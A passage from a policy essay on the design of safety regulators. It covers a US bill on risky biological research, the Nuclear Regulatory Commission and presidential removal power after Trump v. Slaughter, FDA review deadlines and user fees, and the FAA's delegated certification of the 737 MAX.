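The bill would require the board's approval for grants but not for the research itself, so a company could still pay for an experiment the board had refused. Approval would not guarantee funding, so a president could keep the 2026 ban in place even after Congress had passed the bill.

The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The ban on funding without the board's approval would start 180 days after the bill became law, but the section that lets the board give approval would start only after 270 days. For the 90 days in between, agencies could not fund any new high-risk research, however urgent, because the section that starts later also contains the emergency procedure.

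### Breadth, delay and politics

*A Risky Review of Research*, by the biosecurity and biosafety specialists Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024), makes the most detailed case against the bill. It discusses the revised 2024 version, but the clauses it criticises are still in the bill.

Their main complaint is that the board's authority would be too broad. The board could review any federally funded life sciences project, including one that nobody considers high-risk, and block its funding until it reached a decision. Federal agencies spent $42.5 billion on life sciences research in 2020. A board with 25 staff could review little of that research, so the realistic danger is selective use against unpopular projects. The notification rule would also create a lot of paperwork. If NIH alone made 10,000 new awards a year, the board would receive about 40 notices every working day.

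The second objection is delay. The 30-day notice and 120-day review could together take 150 days, and Koblentz and colleagues expect nervous applicants and agencies to label too much research as high-risk, which would slow the board further. ASM (2024) had suggested a limit of about 30 to 60 days. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the board misses its deadline in an ordinary case, but since the agency needs the board's approval, a missed deadline would have the same effect as a refusal.

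The critics also expect political pressure. Two congressional committees could see any of the board's records, and the board would have to answer a request from any member of Congress within 30 days. Koblentz and colleagues think the bill's drafters had the EcoHealth grant in mind when they included the power to audit past research. The appointment rules add to this worry. Only the executive director needs Senate confirmation for a first term, and because the bill does not stagger the first terms, one president could choose the whole board within weeks. The president would have to consider names suggested by senior members of both parties but would not have to choose any of them.

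Their objection to the conflict rules is weaker. They argue that the rules could exclude scientists who have done high-risk research, leaving the board without the knowledge it needs. That is a problem for the executive director's job, but an ordinary member could sit out particular cases, much as members of the HFEA do.

The sponsors' strongest reply is the existing system's record. Morgan Griffith, the Republican who introduced the House version, said that NIH had "proven they are not capable of properly reviewing risky research applications", and cited EcoHealth as an example (Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*, 2025). Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has called for an independent commission to have the final say over NIH's risky grants (Redfield and Moffit, *Washington Must Protect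 Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, 2026). The EcoHealth case supports separating the reviewer from the funder, though one badly monitored grant doesn't prove that NIH reviews everything badly.

Paul has also argued that a permanent board would be better than an outright ban, and that a law lasts longer than an administration's policy, as the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* reported. Later events have supported his case. In less than ten years, researchers have faced a new framework, a broader policy, a suspension and a ban, and the next president could replace the ban as easily as this one replaced the 2024 policy.

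The sponsors changed the text to address some objections. The 2024 revision added the biosafety expert and the emergency procedure, and brought the definitions closer to federal policy, which ASM (2024) called a step in the right direction. The sponsors kept the board's power to review any life sciences grant. They would lose little by dropping it, since the board would still decide disputes about whether a project is high-risk.

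Koblentz and colleagues also warn that strict rules on federal funding could push researchers towards private or foreign funders who check very little. This criticism of the bill is fair, but it applies equally to the 2017 framework, the 2024 policy and the 2026 ban. A licensing statute that covered every laboratory would close the domestic part of the gap, as Britain's laws on embryo and animal research do.

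The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*, but the full Senate never voted on it. The committee approved the reintroduced bill by 11 to 2 in July 2025. It has been eligible for a Senate vote since September 2025, and Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* showed no further action as of June 2026. The House version was still in committee that month, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. Both bills expire if Congress passes neither before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

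## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and presidential control

Paul's bill would let a president dismiss members of the new board only for a stated cause. In 1974, Congress gave the same protection to members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses America's civilian reactors. President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025 without stating a cause, and a year later the Supreme Court struck down the same protection at a similar agency.

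### Splitting safety from promotion

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, a conflict much like that of an NIH institute that reviews the safety of experiments it wants to fund. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor experts testified that they doubted the emergency systems would stop an overheating core from melting. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Its research and promotion went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the NRC took over licensing in January 1975.

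The NRC has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president picks one of them as chair. Under the 1974 Act, a president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This gave them more formal protection against dismissal than members of the HFEA had.

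The split also had a drawback. NRC staff have more reason to fear wrongly approving an application than wrongly refusing one, because the agency would get much of the blame for an accident but gets little credit for cheap electricity.

### How a reactor gets a licence

A company can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for a combined licence that covers both. The steps are roughly these:

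1. The company submits a safety analysis of the design and site, and a report on the environmental effects. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review.
2. Staff engineers compare the design with the regulations, send the company questions and publish a safety evaluation.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established by statute, gives the commissioners its own opinion.
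4. Staff assess the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act.
5. The NRC holds a hearing. The Atomic Energy Act requires one for a power reactor's construction permit even if nobody objects. Neighbours and campaign groups can contest an application before a panel of administrative judges if they show that it affects them and raise a specific objection.
6. The commissioners, or staff acting for them, grant or refuse the licence.

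The NRC's central test is whether public health and safety will have "adequate protection," a phrase Congress did not define. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC can't consider cost when deciding what is adequate, though it can when requiring protection beyond that level.

Unlike embryo and animal regulators, the NRC also has a numerical estimate of the risk. Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply might fail, and combine the results into a yearly probability of core damage. One NRC benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor. The estimates are uncertain, but they give reviewers a specific number to debate.

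The NRC regulates research reactors more lightly than power reactors. Congress told it to impose only the minimum regulation that safety requires, so as to allow "widespread and diverse research and development". About 30 research and test reactors hold licences, mostly at universities. The licence covers the reactor and limits its power and temperature, among other things. Within those limits, the operator's own safety committee can approve most experiments without asking the NRC. This kind of site licence with delegated review works where a few physical limits control most of the danger.

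It still depends on the operator. In February 2021 staff at a government test reactor in Maryland failed to lock a fuel element in place. The element overheated and released radioactive material inside the building. The release posed no significant danger to the public, but the reactor stayed shut for about two years.

### Whether caution stopped new reactors

Trump set out the case against the NRC in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for this, saying that it tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without considering the downsides of such caution, and that it charged applicants by the hour.

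Getting NRC approval is slow and expensive. The Georgia utility that built the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors waited almost four years for its licences. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval.

But the NRC licensed 14 new reactors after 2011, and utilities finished only the two at Vogtle. The owners of the other 12 had permission to build but either never started or abandoned construction. Natural gas had become cheap, demand for electricity had stopped growing, and construction costs had risen far above estimates. The Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and entered service about seven years late. Orders for new reactors had also nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 made regulators stricter.

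This shows that slow licensing wasn't the main obstacle in recent decades, but it doesn't rule out regulation more broadly. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required very expensive changes to plants already under construction. Nobody can count the reactors that companies never proposed because they expected a long and costly review.

The accusation about fees is weaker. By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, however many hours it bills. If it bills applicants less, existing reactor owners pay more, so the agency as a whole doesn't profit from a slow review.

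### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 order

Congress had already acted on the complaint. The ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties in 2024, roughly halved the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. It set a 25-month limit for decisions on certain applications that reuse a licensed design at an existing nuclear site. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. This restored a little of the promotional role that Congress had removed in 1974, but did not change the safety test.

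Trump's order goes much further. It directs the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The clock starts at the first required step and stops only for the applicant's failures. Fixed caps on hourly fees enforce the deadlines, so the NRC would have to finish a slow review without billing the applicant for it. The order also tells the NRC to:

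- reorganise and cut staff in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, though licensing teams may grow
- reduce the advisory committee to the legal minimum
- streamline public hearings
- limit the changes it can demand once construction has started

It also calls for the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. Suppose a million people each receive one extra millisievert, about a third of a normal year's background dose. At a commonly used risk of 5% per sievert, the model predicts 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 cancer deaths. A model with a safe threshold above that dose predicts none. A president who gets an agency to change its model can therefore change the results of many cases without intervening in any individual case.

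The NRC did not resist and said it would "comply with White House directives", as ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025) reported. Its members still had removal protection at that point. Three months earlier, another order had required independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. The NRC now lists that order among those that apply to its rules, for example in *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*.

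In June 2025, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson by email. Hanson, a Democrat, had chaired the NRC until that January and had four years left in his term. He said the president had removed him without cause and contrary to law. A Republican member, Annie Caputo, resigned soon afterwards, which left three of the five seats filled. Later that year, the Financial Times reported that almost 200 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff had left since January.

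The NRC has rewritten its rules more slowly than Trump ordered. It had to propose the changes by 23 February 2026 and finish them by 23 November, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the agency proposed its main, 553-page licensing overhaul about four months late. It made another proposal, on licensing and oversight, in September, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. On 22 October, it published the first major change to reactor rules that it had completed under the order.

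That rule lets companies support their applications with data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. Trump had told the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had already dealt with, and E&E News reported in July 2025 that a DOGE representative had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" such designs. But the final rule still requires applicants to show that they meet the NRC's requirements and to identify differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC clarified the applicant's responsibility after receiving 136 public comments. Even so, the rule gives weight to safety work by a department that promotes nuclear power, although the 1974 split was supposed to keep promotion separate from regulation.

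### Faster work and its quality

The NRC has clearly become faster, but most of the improvement came before the order:

| Application | Submitted | Approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, combined licences | March 2008 | February 2012 | 46 |
| NuScale, first design | December 2016 | August 2020 | 44 |
| Kairos Hermes, test reactor | September 2021 | December 2023 | 26 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 |
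| TerraPower, Kemmerer | March 2024 | March 2026 | 23 |

These are different kinds of approval, so the comparison is rough. Hermes 2 was quick partly because it closely resembled Hermes. The NRC approved NuScale's second design in May 2025, six days after Trump signed the order, so the order is very unlikely to have caused that approval. The order may have sped up TerraPower's construction permit, since staff finished that safety review months ahead of the original schedule, but the ADVANCE Act and pressure from Congress could also explain the early finish.

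None of this shows that the decisions have become worse. Reviews may be faster because staff ask fewer pointless questions. It will also be a long time before the accident record can show whether the decisions are worse. Suppose ten new reactors run for ten years, and careless licensing has raised each reactor's yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of no core damage in those 100 reactor-years would fall only from 99.9% to 99.0%.

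It is concerning that the NRC has lost experienced staff and is narrowing the work of its outside experts. In November 2026 it issued a rule that focuses the advisory committee on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues, partly to meet the order's deadlines. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that the committee's chair supported the change. The change may be sensible, because it leaves the committee more time for what is new. But somebody has to decide beforehand which designs are novel, and a reviewer in a hurry will tend to find fewer of them. A better test of review quality would be to give outside engineers some recent applications and see whether they find serious problems that the staff missed.

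### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In 1926 the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. President Franklin Roosevelt later dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made an exception to its earlier ruling, holding unanimously that Congress could protect FTC members from dismissal. It reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and that the agency therefore exercised none of the president's executive power. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on this model, including the NRC.

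Later justices found the reasoning hard to accept. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the exception to new kinds of agency. Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president. He reasoned that officials who use that power act for the president, and that the president must be able to dismiss them at will, or voters could not hold the president responsible for what they do. The Court found that the FTC used executive power when it wrote binding rules, decided cases against companies and sued them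 in court. It overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that Congress gave these agencies their powers on the understanding that they would be independent. She also argued that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A limit on how many members can come from one party means little if the president can fire everyone from the other, and the FTC was down to two members. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this worry. He wrote that presidents now control powers that Congress might never have given them, and that a president can veto any attempt to take them back.

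### How far the ruling reaches

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Fortune that since the ruling "every federal agency save the Federal Reserve answers to the White House". He concluded in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that an AI regulator would be no exception.

This claim is broader than what the Supreme Court decided. The Court ruled only on the FTC and expressly declined to determine "the fate of officials not before us". It left open whether Congress can protect judges on bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. It also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as they exercise no executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the ruling did not settle the position of "inferior officers",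 whom agency heads appoint and supervise.

Even the exception for the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is less clear-cut than Gadinis's sentence suggests. In *Slaughter* the Court said only that the Reserve might be different, because it follows the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. The governors' protection from removal comes from *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow one about the administration's failure to let Lisa Cook, a Reserve governor, argue her case. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says that important questions remain about how much executive power the Reserve can exercise while its governors have this protection.

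But Gadinis is almost certainly right about an AI regulator. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and refusing a company a licence is a clear example. The same reasoning covers the NRC, which writes binding rules, judges disputes over licences and fines companies. The justices didn't rule on the NRC's removal clause, but it is hard to see how the clause could survive. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics quickly named the NRC as a possible target.

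This means that Congress can probably make a new federal board independent of the president or give it power to refuse licences, but not both. Courts would probably strike down the removal clause in Paul's bill. In earlier cases, judges struck out the invalid clause and left the rest of the law standing, so Congress could vote for an independent board and get one that the president controls. The president would control a cabinet department, such as the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, from the start.

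### What still protects a licensing decision

A president can replace a board's members but not the statute they apply, so if the law sets out when the board must refuse a licence, new members have to follow it too. How much this constrains them depends on the wording. "Adequate protection" leaves plenty of room for a commissioner willing to do what the president wants, whereas Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research leaves none. Congress can also require the board to publish evidence and give written reasons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind.

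Courts can also still review the NRC's decisions after the ruling, but only if someone is entitled to sue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* that Texas could not challenge a licence for a nuclear waste store because it had not been a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. Opponents of a reactor therefore need to join the hearing if they want to challenge the licence in court. If the NRC makes hearings harder to join when it streamlines them, fewer people will be able to challenge its approvals.

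The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, which may persuade a president to choose someone better qualified. It can't stop a dismissal, and it had confirmed Hanson for a new term only a year before he lost his job. Quorum rules give it somewhat more influence. The NRC needs three members to make decisions, so after Hanson and Caputo left, one more departure would have stopped the commissioners from acting until the Senate confirmed a new member. Congress could also require more than a simple majority for each licence.

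Quorum rules affect a licensing body differently from other agencies, because when its board can't act, it can't grant licences and the activity stays illegal. That protects the public from a president who wants to force through a dangerous project. It also gives a president who dislikes a field of research an easy way to stop it, by firing a few members and not replacing them. The British plans to abolish the embryo authority, by contrast, would have moved its licensing to another body.

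Civil service rules may matter most, because commissioners rely on the staff's safety evaluations. Most career staff have considerable legal protection against dismissal, but a president can remove it from jobs that involve making policy. Gorsuch noted that the government had added "tens of thousands" of positions to this category in 2026. The ruling may also weaken the legal basis of civil service protection, according to the Congressional Research Service. A commissioner who wants to license an unsafe reactor now has to overrule a published evaluation and defend that decision in court. If the engineers who write the evaluation could lose their jobs over it, they might leave out their objections.

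## What drug and aircraft approval show about deadlines, fees and delegated checks

There are so few reactors that it will take decades for accidents to show whether faster licensing has made decisions worse. The effects of faster drug approval show up sooner, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves dozens of new drugs a year and large numbers of patients then take them. The FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, mainly judge finished products and do not have to decide whether a piece of research is worth doing. But researchers and investigators have studied their decisions much more closely than those of bodies that license research, so drug and aircraft approvals provide the best available evidence on how deadlines, fees and delegated review affect the quality of decisions.

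### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for trials in people. The trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients.
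3. The company applies for approval. The application includes the trial results, the manufacturing method and a proposed label, and can run to 100,000 pages.
4. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists check the company's analysis. They may consult a committee of outside experts, whose votes do not bind the agency.
5. The FDA approves the drug for particular uses and doses, or tells the company what is missing.
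6. After approval, the FDA monitors reports of side effects. It can require more trials, add a "black box" warning to the label (the most serious kind), or take the drug off the market.

The 30-day wait makes the first step a kind of research licence, which the FDA grants by not objecting.

The FDA receives 100 to 150 drug applications a year and approves about 60% of them, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). Companies have already dropped most failing drugs before they apply. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug trials cost companies far more than the FDA's decision does, and that companies make most of their profit from their newest drugs. A company will therefore soon need the same agency to approve another drug, which gives it a strong reason not to cheat on its current application.

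### Fees that came with target dates

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug, and patients' groups and companies complained. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, now more than $4 million for most new drugs, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide 90% of applications by a target date. The target for standard drugs was initially 12 months, then 10 months after 1997. The target for "priority" drugs, those that could significantly improve on existing treatments, was 6 months. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

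The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites an estimate that fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work by 2022. That figure seems to describe the drug programme, since fees make up a little under half of the whole agency's budget. The institute mainly objects that the FDA has to report to companies on how it spent their fees and whether it met its deadlines. Fertility clinics also pay most of the HFEA's costs, but they don't get deadlines in return.

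The FDA keeps the fee whether it approves or refuses a drug, and an on-time refusal meets the target as well as an on-time approval does. The fees therefore reward speed rather than approval. But a refused company usually comes back with more data, which gives reviewers more work, and the public can see how many drugs the FDA approves each year. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this visibility makes a hurried regulator more likely to approve.

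### Did the deadlines let unsafe drugs through?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others it approved in the same period. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black box warning. The FDA disputed their data, and they published corrected figures four months later:

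| | Original, March 2008 | Corrected, July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved just before the deadline | 97 | 88 |
| Share with a severe safety problem | 14% | 15% |
| Other drugs | 216 | 226 |
| Share with a severe safety problem | 3% | 5% |

FDA officials said they could not reproduce the study's original numbers. Deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the study, the share was less than a third. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready, and the agency had recently told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the study, admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too,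 KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported.

The dispute over approval dates mattered a good deal because the corrected result rests on very few drugs, about 13 of the 88 and 11 of the 226. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But if four of the 13 had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the rates would be 9 of 84 (11%) and 15 of 230 (7%), a difference that could easily be chance.

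In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data, first examining when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, its chance of approval had fallen to about a twelfth of the peak. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in month 12 under a 12-month deadline and in month 10 after the deadline was shortened to 10 months, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

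They then studied the safety of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience, and how new the drug was. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5% of other drugs get a warning, odds 3.27 times as high mean that about 15% of these drugs do, much the same gap as in 2008.

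Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline arrives. That can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group also included drugs that ran past the deadline, and those were presumably at least as difficult. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data, they found a link that was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also disputed the first study, so both sides had already taken positions on the question.

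Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly. They knew of no regulator with a year-end quota, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Companies were not timing their applications to get a December decision, and the December drugs did not look harder to review. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious harm, including deaths, though such reports are a rough measure because popular drugs attract more of them.

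Deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, and they probably made some approvals worse, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They may still have been worth it. A drug that prevents 10,000 deaths a year would save about 11,700 lives by arriving 14 months sooner. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, and say they can't tell whether faster approval saved more lives than that. Much of the benefit probably came from the extra reviewers rather than the deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and Carpenter said in 2008 that Congress should rely more on hiring and less on deadlines.

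### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, is the best-documented recent case of the FDA overriding its advisers. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both large trials of the drug because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined slightly less, by 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other showed no benefit.

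In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and nobody said yes. The FDA's own statisticians were also unconvinced. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway through "accelerated approval", a route it had not asked the committee to consider, and three committee members resigned. Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate for this drug was the amount of amyloid in the brain. In *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, the physician told a House subcommittee that nobody had validated this surrogate and that the advisers had also raised significant safety risks.

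Staff of two House committees investigated the approval and reported in December 2022 that it was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails between the FDA and Biogen in a single year, but could not determine the total because the FDA had not kept proper records. The agency and the company had also written the advisory committee's main briefing document together, so the advisers received a single account of the evidence from the two parties they were supposed to check.

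This was not obviously regulatory capture. Patients' groups wanted the drug badly, and some FDA scientists seem to have sincerely believed it worked. The agency also had good reason to talk to Biogen, which had the data and understood the failed trials better than anybody. But a reviewer who spends a year with an applicant trying to rescue its evidence is no longer well placed to judge it. The European Medicines Agency's experts looked at the same trials and recommended against approval.

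Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials, which left Biogen with almost no customers. The company dropped the drug in 2024 and said its decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Two other drugs that remove amyloid have since modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, so the FDA's guess that removing amyloid would help patients may have been partly right.

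### Vouchers and political pressure in 2025 and 2026

Fast review was common long before the current administration. More than half of the products the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 had at least one special designation or used an expedited pathway, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of these programmes look harmless. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) presents an economic study as evidence that the FDA can speed up approval without making drugs less safe. The study covered "breakthrough" drugs, whose makers get early advice from senior FDA staff, so much of the time saved comes from better-planned trials.

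The national priority vouchers that the FDA announced in June 2025 save time mainly in the final review, which they were meant to cut from 10–12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify by serving any of five national priorities, including affordability and American manufacturing. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 had won approval by November 2026, several at least eight months early. The legal standards stayed the same, and the ordinary review centres kept the final decision. But critics suspected that the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by lowering prices. According to RAPS's *DIA*, Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timetable was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

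Twelve approvals are far too few to show whether the vouchers let unsafe drugs through. Even if rushing had tripled the risk of a severe safety problem from 5% to 15%, there would be a 14% chance that none of the 12 drugs developed one.

Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme, which the health department denied. The FDA had issued no new vouchers since May, when Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the programme, left. This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026), summarising an Associated Press story, reports that the health secretary decided to remove Makary and the White House agreed. Makary had angered drug company executives, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups, and an abrupt decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes did not save his job. Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026)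 reports that Makary has since accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, though as a dismissed official he has an obvious motive to say so.

In August Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, as the replacement (WTOP News, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026). The White House withdrew her nomination in November after support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). The acting commissioner then resigned as well, and Sara Brenner will take over, also in an acting role (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

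The Supreme Court's June ruling against removal protection did not affect FDA commissioners, who never had it. Politicians stayed out of individual drug reviews mostly because, by custom, career scientists made the decisions. The voucher programme weakened that custom by giving a council of senior officials a role in each case. McGovern reports that career scientists have since taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. This suggests that the custom is fairly resilient, though it lasts only as long as the agency's leaders want it to.

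### Letting the manufacturer check its own aircraft

The FAA has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. For most of its history, the agency has delegated much of the checking to engineers who are paid by the manufacturer but act for the FAA when they approve a test or a drawing. In the late 2010s, Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers, and the FAA office that supervised the company had roughly 45 people.

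Checking is feasible on this scale because aviation has settled tests. Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Effect of the failure | Maximum average rate |
|---|---|
| Major (extra work for the crew, some discomfort) | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous (serious injuries, a few deaths) | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
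| Catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The calculation is reliable only if engineers classify the fault correctly. Suppose they rate a fault "major" because they expect pilots to correct it, and that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. At the maximum rate allowed for a major fault, it will occur 30 times a year. If one crew in 100 fails to correct it, an aircraft will crash about every three years.

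### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. The original version worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to agree, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time, could activate repeatedly, and relied on one sensor that measured the wing's angle to the air.

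Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. House investigators later found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test and did not report it to the agency.

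The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 changes. The FAA's test pilots knew about the changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who decide how much training pilots need said they did not. The FAA had meanwhile passed more of the safety assessment to Boeing, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to want MCAS left out, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

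On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

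### The case for delegation and the 2020 reform

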